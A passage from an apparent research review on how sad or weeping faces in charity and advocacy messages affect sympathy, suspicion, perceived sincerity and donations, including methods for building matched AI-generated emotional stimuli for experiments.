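| 2 | 130 | Sympathy | 4.22 | 3.39 | 3.27 |
| 3 | 483 | Sympathy | 3.44 | not used | 3.10 |
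| 4 | 187 | Sympathy | 3.82 | 3.26 | 2.72 |
| 5 | 146 | Sympathy | 3.17 | see below | 2.34 |

In Study 1, participants got the flier at the end of a session, along with their $10 payment and an envelope. They could put any part of the money in the envelope, which everyone sealed and handed in, even if it was empty. Among those who saw a sad child, 77 percent gave something, compared with 52 percent for each of the other faces. The sad face mainly increased the share of people who gave, as donors didn't give reliably more when the child was sad.

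A gain of 25 percentage points is very large for a change of expression on a flier. But with about 50 people per version, the margin of error is roughly 15 points, so the true gain could be as low as 10.

Study 2 tested for emotional contagion. Participants who saw a sad child felt sadder (2.38 on a five-point scale, against 1.80 after a neutral face), and the sadder they felt, the more sympathy they reported. Their own sadness statistically accounted for a little over half of the link between the child's expression and their sympathy. Small and Verrochi call this full mediation because the remainder just missed significance (p = 0.062), but it was still nearly half of the link. Both the sadness and sympathy scales include the word "upset", which may make the two look more closely related than they are.

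They also asked participants what had caused their sympathy. Participants credited their own sympathetic nature and the child's age more than the child's expression, and those who had seen the sad face rated the expression as no more important than the others did. Viewers' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether the expression influenced them.

Study 3 matters most for messages that tell a story. It compared only happy and sad faces. Half the participants read a description of the boy's advanced cancer, and half saw only the flier. Within each half, some had to remember a seven-digit number and others a two-digit one.

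Among people given the easy number and no story, the sad face raised sympathy from 2.52 to 3.34. Among those who had also read the story, it made no difference (3.56 for the sad face and 3.64 for the happy one). People who know that a boy has advanced cancer don't seem to need a sad face to understand that his situation is bad. The story raised sympathy by about 0.7 points on average, twice as much as the sad face did.

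With the seven-digit number, the sad face was about 0.3 points ahead whether or not participants had read the story. Small and Verrochi conclude that contagion is automatic and that careful thought about other information overrides it. On this account, a busy reader takes in the story but doesn't think about it hard enough to counter the effect of the face.

Small and Verrochi's numbers don't quite fit an automatic process. Among people with no story to think about, having to remember the harder number shrank the effect of the face from 0.8 points to 0.3. This looks more like the kite-surfing experiment by van Kleef and colleagues, where a memory task nearly eliminated the effect of a face. With roughly 60 people in each of the eight groups, chance often produces gaps of 0.3, although Small and Verrochi report them as significant. *Dual-Process Reasoning in Charitable Giving Learning from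 Non-results* (2017), which combined vivid images of a charity's beneficiaries with a number to remember, didn't find the predicted interaction. The effect of the story is worth planning for, but it's still unclear what distraction does.

In Study 4, participants saw ten advertisements for five seconds each, and before each new one they could avoid seeing children by choosing a wilderness charity over a children's charity. The photographs came from real charities' websites. Participants chose the children's charity equally often whether its children looked sad, neutral or happy, and the sad faces still produced the most sympathy. This suggests that viewers may not skip a weeping messenger, though scrolling past a video at home is easier than choosing between two charities in a cubicle.

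Study 5 tested whether sadness from any source raises sympathy. Some participants saw sad or happy children, as before. Others wrote about things that made them sad or happy, then saw neutral faces. Participants who saw sad faces felt more sympathy than those who saw happy faces (3.17 and 2.34), but those who wrote about sad things felt no more than those who wrote about happy things (3.13 and 3.24). Small and Verrochi take this as evidence that the sadness has to come from the victim.

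But the people who saw neutral faces were about as sympathetic as those who saw sad ones. The gap between the sad and happy faces could therefore come entirely from smiling children looking as if they needed no help. The writing task makes the comparison less reliable, since only the neutral-face groups had written about emotional events.

### Sympathy and suspicion together

Small and Verrochi did not measure what people thought of the charity's motives, but they warned that an intensely sad expression "might appear phony and posed" and put people off. Kang, Leliveld and Ferraro (2022) examined this problem in *The impact of facial emotional expression on the effectiveness of charitable advertisements*, which reports five studies with 2,141 participants in total.

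The sad face again raised sympathy, but it also made viewers suspect more strongly that the organization was trying to manipulate them. Donations rose with sympathy and fell with suspicion, and the facial expression had no overall effect on them. In *Facial Emotion in Charity Ads*, a summary for fundraisers, Koutsoupia adds that viewers could find the tactic unfair or inappropriate even when they thought the cause was noble.

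Invented numbers show how a display can affect people in two ways and still leave the average gift unchanged. Suppose that, compared with a neutral face, a weeping one raises sympathy by 0.30 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of sympathy raises donations by 0.40. Suppose that it also raises suspicion by 0.40, and that each standard deviation of suspicion lowers donations by 0.30. To get the effect along each path, multiply its two steps, and then add the paths together:

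Through sympathy: 0.30 × 0.40 = +0.12

Through suspicion: 0.40 × −0.30 = −0.12

Total effect on donations: 0.12 − 0.12 = 0

The tears changed both what viewers felt and what they thought of the campaign, but the two effects on donations cancelled out, so a study that recorded only donations would find no effect. A small change in either one would make the tears raise or lower donations. If a subtler display raised suspicion by only 0.20, the effect through suspicion would shrink to −0.06 and the tears would raise donations by 0.06.

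By the same arithmetic, the paths can cancel for one outcome but not for another. Kang and colleagues found that the sad face worsened attitudes towards the advertising campaign, because suspicion tended to affect those attitudes more than sympathy did. If each standard deviation of suspicion lowered attitudes by 0.50 instead of 0.30, and the effect of sympathy stayed the same, the total would be 0.12 − 0.20 = −0.08. A charity could then raise as much money as usual while its audience liked the campaign a little less, and it would miss this change if it tracked only donations.

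This kind of analysis has a weakness that larger samples don't fix. Researchers assign the face at random, so they can be fairly sure that it caused the rise in sympathy and suspicion, but they don't randomly assign the sympathy or suspicion. People who distrust charities in general will suspect a sad advertisement and keep their money, but they would have kept it after a neutral advertisement too. The measured effects of sympathy and suspicion on giving could therefore be partly spurious, even when the overall null result is sound. To test the effect of suspicion properly, researchers would have to raise or lower it directly, for example by telling some viewers that a campaign had picked the saddest of twenty takes.

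Kang and colleagues' five studies deserve more weight on the overall effect than Study 1 of Small and Verrochi, because they had many more participants and the first small experiment on a question often overstates the effect. But with an average of about 430 people each, the five studies can't rule out a small effect in either direction. The effect on donations is probably near zero, perhaps slightly positive.

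### When distress helps, does nothing or harms

The table uses these findings to give planning values for comparing distress with a neutral or controlled display. The sympathy and Study 1 donation figures come from Small and Verrochi's reported averages and test results.

| Outcome | Effect of distress, in standard deviations | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of a woman who reports a rape | 0.2 to 0.5 | Fairly firm: 20 experiments, though some individual studies find nothing |
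| Credibility of a man, or of a victim of another crime | Possibly near zero | Weak: few and small experiments |
| Sympathy for a pictured child | 0.4 to 0.7 | Moderate: two studies from the same laboratory |
| Donations | About 0.5 in Small and Verrochi's first study, no effect in Kang and colleagues | Conflicting, with the larger body of data favoring no effect |
| Attitude to the campaign | Negative | Moderate: five studies by the same team |

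Distress helps most when the audience expects it. A rape complainant who cries fits what observers expect of her, and a child who looks mildly sad fits an appeal for cancer research. It may also help if the emotion matches the words. Research described by the Rotterdam School of Management found that charity appeals did best when picture and text had the same tone, whether positive or negative. A weeping flood victim should therefore do better with "The river took our house" than with "With your help, the town will be safe by spring."

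A distressed face also helps more when viewers have little other information. A detailed story may already have produced most of the sympathy that a weeping messenger's face could add. The sentence about the flood wall is short enough for the face to add some sympathy, but a three-minute account of the flood may not be.

The audience's relationship to charity can reverse the effect. The Conversation's *Do happy faces or sad faces raise more money?* reports an experiment in which sad pictures made people with little involvement in charities more willing to give, while happy pictures did so for highly involved people. In a mixed sample, the two reactions could cancel out. CEIBS's *How donors’ regulatory focus changes the effectiveness of a sadness-evoking charity appeal*, a business school article, describes a similar split. Sadness put off donors with a "prevention focus", who mainly want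 to avoid losses and mistakes, because it made them think about the charity's tactics. It put these donors off less when the researchers distracted them. That suggests another reading of Small and Verrochi's Study 3, in which the memory task may have kept people from growing suspicious.

Eye contact might matter too, and a generated speaker usually looks straight at the viewer. In *The Interaction of Facial Expression and Donor-Recipient Eye Contact in Donation Intentions* (2021), 201 people saw a boy in need who was either smiling or crying, with his eyes visible or covered, and said how much they would give, up to $9. Averaged across the two eye conditions, his expression made no difference. People offered more to the smiling boy than the crying boy when his eyes were visible ($5.77 against $4.47), but less when they were covered ($4.57 against $5.70). I would treat this result as tentative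 because the amounts were hypothetical and the experiment used only one child and no neutral face. A study could easily test it by having the same synthetic messenger cry once while looking towards the camera and once while looking down.

Harm is most likely when viewers start thinking about who chose to show them the tears. Kang and colleagues found that a sad image damaged attitudes less when it was less prominent in the advertisement. They found the same basic pattern in cause-related marketing, where a company links a purchase to a donation. In a video where a weeping face fills the screen throughout, the sad image is about as prominent as it can be.

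None of these charity studies compared mild, moderate and intense sadness on the same face. Small and Verrochi used photographs showing mild sadness, and cautioned that a sadder advertisement might make people feel helpless or turn their attention to their own troubles. A generator can produce sobbing as easily as a downcast look, but Small and Verrochi never tested sobbing, so designers can't assume that the 0.4 to 0.7 from their sympathy results applies to it.

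## Measuring whether the emotion seems authentic

A viewer may doubt that a weeping messenger is really sad, that tears suit the occasion, that she is honest, or that she exists at all. A viewer may have one of these doubts without the others, and their consequences may differ. In the charity experiments by Kang and colleagues, suspicion of the organization's motives offset the sympathy that a sad face aroused. Researchers have to ask about each doubt separately to learn which ones a display raises.

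### What to ask

These wordings would suit a study of the synthetic flood victim. Andrews and colleagues used similar items to measure appropriateness, trust and the aim to persuade.

| What it measures | Item | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | "Which emotion, if any, do her face and voice show?" | Sadness, fear, anger, happiness, another emotion, none |
| Perceived sincerity | "Her face and voice show what she really feels." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |
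| Appropriateness | "How appropriate is her response to the flood?" | 1 (not at all) to 7 (very) |
| Trustworthiness | "She is trustworthy." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |
| Aim to persuade | "Her goal is to persuade." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |
| Inferred manipulative intent | "The way she looks and sounds is a tactic to get something from viewers." | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |
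| Perceived realness | "The woman in this clip is an actual person, not a computer-generated one." | 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely) |

People who watch the neutral version have to answer the same questions, so an item like "Her tears are genuine" won't work. The sincerity item makes sense for both versions because a viewer can also think a composed woman is hiding her grief.

An emotional expression that is easier to recognize can seem less sincere. In *Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions* (2018), observers judged whether a face showed an emotion and whether the person felt it. They were more likely to say a face showed sadness when the expression was posed, but more likely to say the person felt sad when it was genuine. A designer who keeps the clip that most viewers label as sad may therefore choose the one that looks most posed.

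The two items about influence also differ. A flood victim who asks for a flood wall obviously wants to persuade people. Viewers may not hold that against her, but they probably will object if they see her manner as a tactic.

The question of whether the clip is real comes last because it suggests to viewers that the clip might be generated. Researchers can't rely on viewers' comments instead, because these can be ambiguous. One participant in an experiment by Andrews and colleagues wrote, "She's probably as fake as climate change is," which could mean that the woman was insincere or that she didn't exist.

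Averaging several items into one score makes sense when the items mean nearly the same thing. In *The honesty behind tears*, Wróbel, Zickfeld and Ciesielski (2025) asked people in four countries whether an expression was "authentic" and whether it was "genuine", and the answers correlated at 0.86 to 0.89. Their two items for manipulativeness, "manipulative" and "knowing how to behave to get what he/she wants", correlated at only 0.34 to 0.54, so the researchers dropped the second from their main analysis. The seven items in the table are even less alike. Andrews and colleagues stated in their preregistrations that they did not intend their authenticity items to form a joint scale, and their results support that decision.

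### Six experiments with emotional strangers

In *Emotions on Our Screens*, Andrews and colleagues report six preregistered experiments with about 6,400 participants. In most versions, a fictitious woman, Patricia Merrill, reacted to climate change, and participants judged either her or the journalist who quoted her.

In Study 1, 865 people read a short news article about adults who decide against having children because of climate change. It quoted a teacher who often thought about the issue. In some versions, the teacher was also so overwhelmed by sadness or fear that it was hard to get through the day. Participants rated these emotional responses as less appropriate than the neutral response, though still more appropriate than not. The results were similar for sadness and fear, and whether the teacher was called Patrick or Patricia.

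Study 2 tested whether the people who objected were simply those who disagreed with the teacher. In it, 1,200 people read a television news transcript about a plan to teach climate change in schools. Merrill, now the mother of a ninth grader, either supported or opposed the plan. In half the versions, the presenter added that thinking about the issue made Merrill cry. On a scale from 0 to 1, this sentence lowered ratings of how appropriate her response was from 0.67 to 0.58 among people on her side of the climate debate, and from 0.38 to 0.32 among people on the other side. People who agreed with Merrill gave her much higher ratings overall, but they still rated her lower when she was said to cry.

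The 1,000 participants in Study 3 answered questions about the journalist who had chosen to quote Merrill. Including a sad or fearful quotation didn't reliably change how appropriate they found the article, how credible they found the journalist, or how much they thought the journalist was trying to persuade them.

In Study 4, 1,171 people read the same sad message as a text to a friend, a comment on a news article, a post on X or a quotation in a news story. Andrews and colleagues expected the sadness to seem less authentic in more public channels, and more authentic when a journalist had selected it. They found little support for either idea. Merrill seemed slightly less trustworthy on X than in a text message (by 0.035, p = 0.045), but ratings of sincerity, sadness and the aim to persuade didn't differ reliably between the two. The news quotation and the X post didn't differ reliably on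 any measure. In a separate check, 75 percent of participants said that the journalist had more control over the final quotation than the person quoted, which suggests that people did understand the journalist's role.

A text message to a friend may not feel private when a stranger reads it in an online survey, so real channels could matter more than the ones in the survey did. Study 4 also had no neutral message, so it compares ways of delivering sadness but can't measure the effect of the sadness itself.

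### Adding a face

Only the last two experiments varied Merrill's facial expression, and they are the only ones that both varied emotion and measured how sincere she seemed. Study 5 showed 1,001 people either a post on X without a face or a screenshot of a TikTok post with Merrill's face over the cover of a United Nations climate report. Every post used the same sad words, but her expression on TikTok was either sad or neutral. Study 6 showed about 1,160 people a TikTok screenshot with a sad face, a neutral face or no face. Her words were neutral and only recommended the report.

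The table shows how ratings changed from the neutral face to the sad one, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Rating of Merrill | Study 5 (sad words) | Study 6 (neutral words) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | −0.075 | −0.07 |
| Sincere | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Trustworthy | −0.061 | −0.05 |
| Sad | No reliable difference | +0.20 |
| Aiming to persuade | No reliable difference | About −0.01 |

A drop of 0.11 would be about two-thirds of a point on a seven-point question. The words stayed the same within each experiment, so these effects come from the display alone. The sad face lowered the ratings even when the words were neutral, so the drop can't be explained only by a sad face seeming excessive on top of sad words.

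In Study 6, a single combined score would have hidden the effects of the sad face. Viewers noticed more sadness and trusted Merrill less. But if the persuasion item is reversed, so that a high score is favorable to Merrill on every item, the five changes are −0.07, −0.07, −0.05, +0.20 and about +0.01, which average only 0.004.

In Study 5, participants rated how sad Merrill was, and the sad face didn't raise their ratings, presumably because she had already told everyone she was sad. A recognition item should be about the face and voice instead, or emotional words may hide a successful change of expression.

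In Study 6, Merrill seemed sadder with a neutral face than with no face (by 0.13), even though earlier raters had judged the photograph to be neutral. Both faces also made her seem more intent on persuading than no face did, by 0.05 for the neutral one and 0.04 for the sad one. The increase is small and comes from showing a face at all, since the sad expression added nothing to it.

So the sad face made Merrill seem less sincere but no more eager to persuade. Participants' comments suggest that they suspected other motives. Some thought she wanted sympathy or "clout", and one complained of people "faking an emotion on purpose for attention". An item about persuasion doesn't measure that suspicion, so the wording in the first table refers to getting "something" from viewers.

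TikTok users trusted Merrill more than non-users did when the post showed a neutral face or no face, but not reliably more when she looked sad. Faces may have distracted people from the report. Among participants who left comments, 19 percent asked for more information or complained that it was missing when there was no face, compared with 13 percent when the face was neutral and 8 percent when it was sad. Andrews and colleagues hadn't predicted this pattern, so it is only tentative evidence.

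### Why this isn't evidence that emotion backfires

The faces were still photographs of real people, from a research collection in which models perform different emotions. Participants saw no movement and heard no emotion in a voice, and one wondered whether the emotion would "look more real as a video". It might, but movement might also have made the performance more obvious. Viewers who doubted the sadness were in a sense right, because the models were performing. But the people who originally rated the collection had found the expressions sincere, so the TikTok setting may have caused some of the doubt.

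The reason for the emotion matters too. Merrill was sad about climate change in general, and Andrews and colleagues deliberately left out people who had lost homes in a disaster. They point out that observers sympathize more when the cause of the emotion is more severe, and may even find calm inappropriate in extreme cases. Wróbel and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed ratings of photographs by 7,007 people in 41 countries. Digitally added tears raised perceived honesty by 0.58 standard deviations when the situation was negative, but made practically no difference (−0.04) when it was neutral. A flood victim has an obvious reason to cry, so viewers may penalize her tears less than Merrill's sad face, or not at all.

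Only Studies 1 and 2 measured opinions about climate change or willingness to act, and both used written emotion, so the experiments can't show whether a sad face makes a message more or less persuasive. In Study 2, Merrill's crying didn't affect participants' stated intentions to sign a petition, attend a protest, talk to friends or vote for climate action.

Some accounts of the research claim otherwise. None of the six experiments tested the claim in the headline of Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas*. The article also attributes the TikTok result to "actual tears or trembling voice", but participants saw a silent screenshot. Humintell's *When Emotion Backfires on Social Media*, a post by a company that sells training in social influence, concludes that emotional expression may reduce persuasive impact and advises communicators to use it sparingly.

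Andrews was more careful when interviewed for the university press release that Neuroscience News republished. She said the backlash "seems localized to the person who's being emotional" and that participants were no less worried about climate change. *Emotions on Our Screens* explicitly leaves the question of persuasion open and raises the possibility that an emotional post persuades each viewer less but attracts enough extra attention to persuade more people overall.

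### Telling real sadness from posed sadness

If viewers could reliably detect posed sadness, researchers could predict from how a clip was made whether viewers would doubt it. Adults can detect posed sadness in faces to some extent. According to *A Call for the Empirical Investigation of Tear Stimuli* (2020), research on genuine sadness is limited, but participants in one study distinguished it from posed sadness as well as they distinguished real smiles from posed ones. *Recognizing Genuine From Posed Facial Expressions* (2020) describes conflicting evidence on fear. In one study people could distinguish genuine from posed fear, but in another neither adults nor children could. *Children can discriminate the authenticity of happy but not sad or fearful* faces (2015) reports that children also have trouble with sadness.

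Crying is harder to judge. In *The Damaging Effects of Perceived Crocodile Tears for a Crier's Image*, van Roeyen, Riem and colleagues (2020) showed 202 people eight silent clips, each two to seven seconds long, four of people really crying and four of actors. Viewers classified 57 percent of the clips correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They mistook acted crying for real 48 percent of the time and real crying for fake 38 percent of the time.

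The clips were short and had no sound, so people may be better at spotting fake tears in a full video. But an actor who cries by recalling a painful memory sheds real tears for an unrelated reason, so viewers may have nothing to detect.

On a scale from 1 to 100, viewers gave criers an average of 58 for sincerity when they thought the tears were real and 24 when they thought them fake. Whether the tears were actually real made much less difference, with averages of 45 for real tears and 40 for fake ones. Ratings of manipulativeness followed the same pattern, averaging 24 when viewers thought the tears were real and 51 when they thought them fake, compared with 34 for tears that were actually real and 38 for those that were fake. Researchers therefore have to measure how sincere each clip seems, because a genuine recording may not seem sincere and a performance may.

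Even then, the ratings reflect more than sincerity. In *A database of heterogeneous faces for studying naturalistic expressions* (2023), people rated more intense expressions as more genuine, with a correlation of 0.45 across 1,000 photographs. A sobbing face may score higher than a downcast one just because it shows more emotion. The rating scale can matter too. *Development and validation of a natural dynamic facial expression stimulus set* (2023) notes that two research teams got different genuineness ratings for the same posed smiles, possibly because they used different scales. A sincerity score of 4.5 out of 7 means little unless people rated another version of the clip on the same scale.

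Repetition also affects the answers. In one experiment by Wróbel and colleagues, each participant rated five faces in a row, and those who saw tearful faces rated them as less authentic and less honest as the series went on. Showing each viewer a single clip avoids this problem.

### Why sincerity ratings can't explain persuasion

Suppose that viewers of the weeping flood victim rate her sincerity and then decide how much to donate, and those who find her sincere give more. This correlation doesn't establish that perceived sincerity raised their donations, or that a more convincing face would raise more money.

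But as with suspicion in the charity experiments, researchers haven't randomly assigned this belief, so it may reflect traits the viewers already had. Wróbel and colleagues found that tears raised a person's perceived honesty less when the observer scored higher on psychopathy, a trait that involves callousness and low empathy. Such observers might also donate less whether or not the person asking cries.

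Deciding to give can also make the woman in the appeal seem more sincere, because the viewer then has a reason to think she deserves the money. Asking about sincerity before the donation doesn't remove this problem, because people form an opinion of the appeal while they watch. The question may also change how much they give.

An invented example shows how the ratings can be misleading. A charity shows the neutral version to 100 people and the weeping version to another 100. Each group has 50 generous people, who always give $6, and 50 guarded people, who always give $2. Neither the tears nor the perceived sincerity affects anyone's gift, but the tears make the guarded viewers suspicious.

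| | Neutral version | Weeping version |
|---|---|---|
| Generous viewers who find her sincere | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Guarded viewers who find her sincere | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Average gift from everyone | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Average gift from those who find her sincere | $4.00 | $5.20 |
| Average gift from those who don't | $4.00 | $2.80 |

Among people who saw the weeping version, those who believed her gave $2.40 more than those who didn't, even though belief had no effect on giving. Comparing the versions using only viewers who found her sincere is also misleading. The tears then seem to raise gifts by $1.20, because most of the guarded people who saw them didn't find her sincere and were excluded.

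Researchers can easily condition on a post-treatment variable by accident when they exclude participants who "failed" a question about whether the emotion was convincing. Andrews and colleagues left a similar check out of Study 4, partly because excluding people who fail can bias the results and partly because the question might have influenced other answers. They ran the check on a separate sample instead, which avoids both problems.

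Van Roeyen's study has the same weakness. The large gap in ratings between criers whom viewers believed and those they didn't may come from something else about the people in the clips. A person with a kind face might seem both more reliable and more likely to be crying for real. Van Roeyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing real and fake crying by the same actor, or having participants rate each person's neutral face several weeks earlier. Either change would help control for differences between criers, but differences between viewers would remain.

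Statistical mediation, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured belief, doesn't solve the problem either. In their first experiment, Wróbel and colleagues found that people who rated an expression as more authentic also rated the person as much more honest (a standardized coefficient of 0.66). But the authenticity items were "authentic" and "genuine", and the honesty items included "honest" and "sincere". People who answer such similar questions one after another will give similar answers whether or not seeming authentic makes a person seem honest.

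### Randomizing the reasons for doubt

Researchers can randomly assign information that makes a belief more or less likely, even though they can't assign the belief itself. Wróbel and colleagues did this by changing what the person in the photograph was trying to do. They asked 250 people to describe times when someone had manipulated them with tears, or when they had done it themselves, and used the answers to write ten pairs of situations. In one pair, the person either talked to a medical receptionist while waiting to see a doctor or tried to get the receptionist to let them jump the waiting list. Some participants saw each situation with a tearful face, and others saw it with a dry one.

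The manipulative situations lowered perceived honesty by roughly 0.4 standard deviations in each of two experiments. The evidence is less clear on whether they changed the effect of tears. In the first experiment, with 1,893 people, tears made expressions seem less authentic in manipulative situations (by 0.17 standard deviations) but not in the others. In the second, with 1,595 people, the effect of tears did not reliably differ between manipulative and other situations.

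The same approach would work for the flood victim. Half the viewers of each version could read that a neighbor filmed her on the day she returned to her house. The other half could read that the campaign filmed her in a studio and picked the best of twenty takes. The researchers would then compare the display effect under the two descriptions:

Effect of doubt on the display effect = (weeping − neutral, studio) − (weeping − neutral, neighbor)

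Suppose average gifts rise from $4.00 to $4.60 with tears when a neighbor did the filming, but fall from $3.70 to $3.50 when the campaign did. The display effects are +$0.60 and −$0.20, so the studio description makes the tears $0.80 less effective. It also lowers gifts by $0.30 when the woman doesn't cry, presumably because donors distrust the campaign in general. Researchers can use the neutral versions to separate that loss from the effect on the tears.

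A description must be strong enough to change perceived sincerity. The channels in Study 4 by Andrews and colleagues changed it by only about 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale, so naming a different platform probably won't be enough. Researchers can test descriptions on a separate sample first. If the messenger is synthetic, both descriptions of the filming are false, and researchers need to tell participants this afterwards.

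A description may also change more than how sincere the person seems. The manipulative situations used by Wróbel and colleagues made expressions seem less appropriate as well as less authentic, so any effect on donations could come from either. Researchers can also randomize whether they tell viewers that a face is AI-generated, but this changes how real the face seems too. The best remedy is to use several cues with different side effects. These could include how the campaign chose the footage, what the woman stands to gain, and whether she knew anyone was filming. If all the cues weaken the effect of the tears, doubt about her sincerity is the most likely reason.

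## Making synthetic faces and voices that differ only in emotion

To measure a display effect, researchers need two versions of a message that match in everything but the emotion. If they ask a generator for a calm flood victim and then for a weeping one, it may well produce two different people. Even if the person stays the same, the weeping version may look older, talk more slowly or have odd-looking skin, and viewers could react to any of these instead of the tears.

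### Building the two versions

The procedure has five steps, and each can fail in a way that a pretest can reveal.

| Step | What can go wrong | Sign in the pretest |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the script | The words suit only one version | Raters find the neutral version implausible or cold |
| Fix the identity | The distressed face looks like a slightly different person | Face-comparison software finds two people, or age ratings differ |
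| Generate both versions | The distress is too weak, or looks like another emotion | Raters answer "anger" or "none" for the distressed version |
| Match length and quality | The distressed version is slower, quieter or blurrier | Durations and loudness differ, or realness ratings drop |
| Pretest | Too few people rate the clips to reveal a mismatch | The margin of error is too wide to rule out a large difference |

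The script comes first because it limits which expressions are plausible. *Assessing the integration of social information using AI-generated videos* (Compensis, 2026), a pilot study from the University of Bamberg, used 48 short clips made with D-ID, software that animates portraits so they speak. In some clips the avatar's expression fitted the sentence, and in others it clashed, as when a sad face said "I passed the exam." The 47 participants gave the fitting clips an average plausibility rating of 83 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the clashing ones 44. Ratings of emotional intensity differed less, at 65 for the fitting clips and 55 for the clashing ones.

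The words changed along with how well the expression fit them, so these differences aren't effects of the expression alone. But the 40-point drop suggests that a neutral version may seem implausible as well as cold. Neutral avatars did well with ordinary statements such as "I love my dog" (85). The safest script therefore states facts without mentioning feelings, since people can say "The river took our house" either calmly or in tears.

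*Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research* (Hareli and David, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure for the next two steps. One of its two sets of images shows 24 invented people, each with a sad, neutral, happy and angry expression. Hareli and David started from the sad face and edited it into the others, because editing in the other direction produced unreliable sadness or changed the person. When an edited face stopped resembling the original, they redrew its features to match or swapped the original face back in. Face-comparison software then scored all four versions of each person as the same individual, while photographs of different people scored about 13 percent on average.

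A researcher can prompt an image generator for an emotion by naming it, describing the position of the head and face, or telling a short story that would provoke it. *Measuring Emotion Perception Ability Using AI-Generated Stimuli* borrowed all three methods from instructions for human actors. Describing the face probably suits a matched pair best, since the two prompts can then be identical except for that description. A story about a flood might add wet hair and a ruined kitchen to the distressed version.

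Hareli and David found that even elaborate prompts produced inconsistent expressions, so they trained small add-on models for the generator, one for each combination of emotion and gender. They trained each model on 15 photographs from a research collection. They then edited every image until Py-Feat, a program that classifies facial expressions, rated the intended emotion at least 95 percent likely.

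That threshold makes the sadness easy to recognize, but it also favors textbook expressions. In earlier research, observers recognized sadness more often in posed faces than in genuine ones. For a study of persuasion, a lower threshold and human ratings of sincerity would probably work better.

Gaze also needs attention because it can change how believable an emotional face looks. *How eye contact shapes the believability of computer-generated faces* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Julia Haile and colleagues with still faces made in professional animation software. Among 150 adults, sad faces became more believable the further down they looked. A second experiment with 64 people confirmed this and found that looking sideways made sadness less believable. For fearful faces, a sideways gaze made no reliable difference.

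If a generator lowers the eyes whenever it produces sadness, the distressed version will differ from the neutral one in eye contact as well as emotion. Keeping the eyes on the camera throughout would fix that but might make the sadness less convincing. A compromise is to have the woman look at the camera in both versions but glance down while saying the same words in each.

Pace is the hardest thing to match. Sad people tend to speak more slowly, and the synthetic voices that Rabin and colleagues tested slowed down when prompted to sound polite. Whether slowness counts as part of the display depends on the question. A campaign that wants to know how persuasive a weeping messenger is should keep her natural pace, while a researcher who wants to isolate the tears and the trembling should make the clips equally long. Adding a second neutral version, slowed to the length of the distressed one,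 would serve both purposes, and the difference in persuasion between the two neutral versions would measure the effect of pace.

The clips should also share the same resolution, compression, loudness and background. Compensis watched every clip and regenerated those with impossible lip movements or implausible eye movements. This is sensible, but weeping clips may fail more often than calm ones, in which case the weeping clips that are kept will have been more heavily selected. Researchers can avoid this by generating the same number of candidates for each version and choosing among them by the same written rule.

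Two clips with equal pitch and pace can still differ in something nobody measured. Damann, Knox and Lucas, who study the effects of speech style, show that analyses based on summary measures of sound and video are biased unless those measures capture every nonverbal way the speech affects listeners. Human raters therefore have to compare the clips as well.

### Reading the pretest

The raters should be people who won't take part in the main study. They can answer the questions on recognition, sincerity and realness from the previous section, and estimate the woman's age. *The Emotional Crying Behavior Dataset (ECBD)* adds two useful scales, one for tears (from none to intense) and one for the facial expression (from subtle to exaggerated). On a single intensity scale, a still face with streaming tears and a contorted face with dry eyes might get the same score.

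Hareli and David's data are an example of an imperfect match. In their last study, 731 people each rated one image from the set of 24 invented people on scales from 0 to 6.

| Rating | Neutral faces | Sad faces |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 2.73 | 5.13 |
| Fear | 1.85 | 2.33 |
| Intensity of the expression | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| Naturalness of the expression | 3.97 | 2.91 |
| Authenticity of the expression | 4.01 | 3.53 |

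Raters clearly saw sadness in the sad faces, but they also saw some in the neutral faces, so the difference in perceived sadness was 2.4 points. The sad faces looked less natural by about 0.65 standard deviations and less authentic by about 0.3. Editing isn't an obvious explanation, since Hareli and David made the neutral faces by editing the sad ones. They point out that posed photographs of real people show a similar ranking, with happiness seeming most genuine, then sadness, then anger. The problem may therefore be posed sadness in general rather than the generator.

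Researchers shouldn't try to remove every such difference. Whether the grief looks natural or sincere is a judgment about the emotion, and it is one way a display helps or harms the message. The study should measure that judgment, but making the two versions equal on it could weaken the display until little of it remains. Researchers should, however, match the versions on realness and apparent age. If the weeping woman looks more computer-generated or five years younger, viewers may respond differently for reasons unrelated to grief.

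Hareli and David's other set of images, which used different invented people for each expression, had small problems of this kind. Happy people looked about 31 years old, neutral people 34 and sad people 35. On a scale from 0 (definitely a real person) to 6 (definitely AI-generated), sad women averaged 2.82 and happy women 1.87. In the set that kept each person's identity constant, expression had no reliable effect on how real people looked and no overall effect on how old they looked. These results are a good reason to use the same face in both versions and to be wary of using a smiling version as the comparison.

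However, a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be large. The realness ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so with 30 raters per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 1 point. The pretest could easily miss a gap as large as the one between sad and happy women. Researchers should decide beforehand what difference they can tolerate, say half a point, and accept the pair only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. This takes at least 123 raters per version, and more if the observed difference isn't exactly zero.

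Choosing the best clip from several candidates also takes many raters. With about 15 raters per image, Hareli and David's average ratings of the intended emotion had a reliability of 0.63, where 1 would mean that the choice of raters added no noise to the averages. By the standard formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 37 raters per image.

### Generated expressions compared with posed ones

Findings differ on whether people recognize emotions better in generated faces or in photographs. OwnYourAI's *AI-generated face images of emotional expressions*, a consultancy's summary of a study with the same title, reports that participants correctly labeled 91 percent of the expressions that ChatGPT's image generator produced and 84 percent of those in posed photographs. They also rated the generated expressions as more intense (6.40 against 5.77). The summary doesn't name the researchers or give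 the number of participants, so these figures deserve less weight than figures from a full paper.

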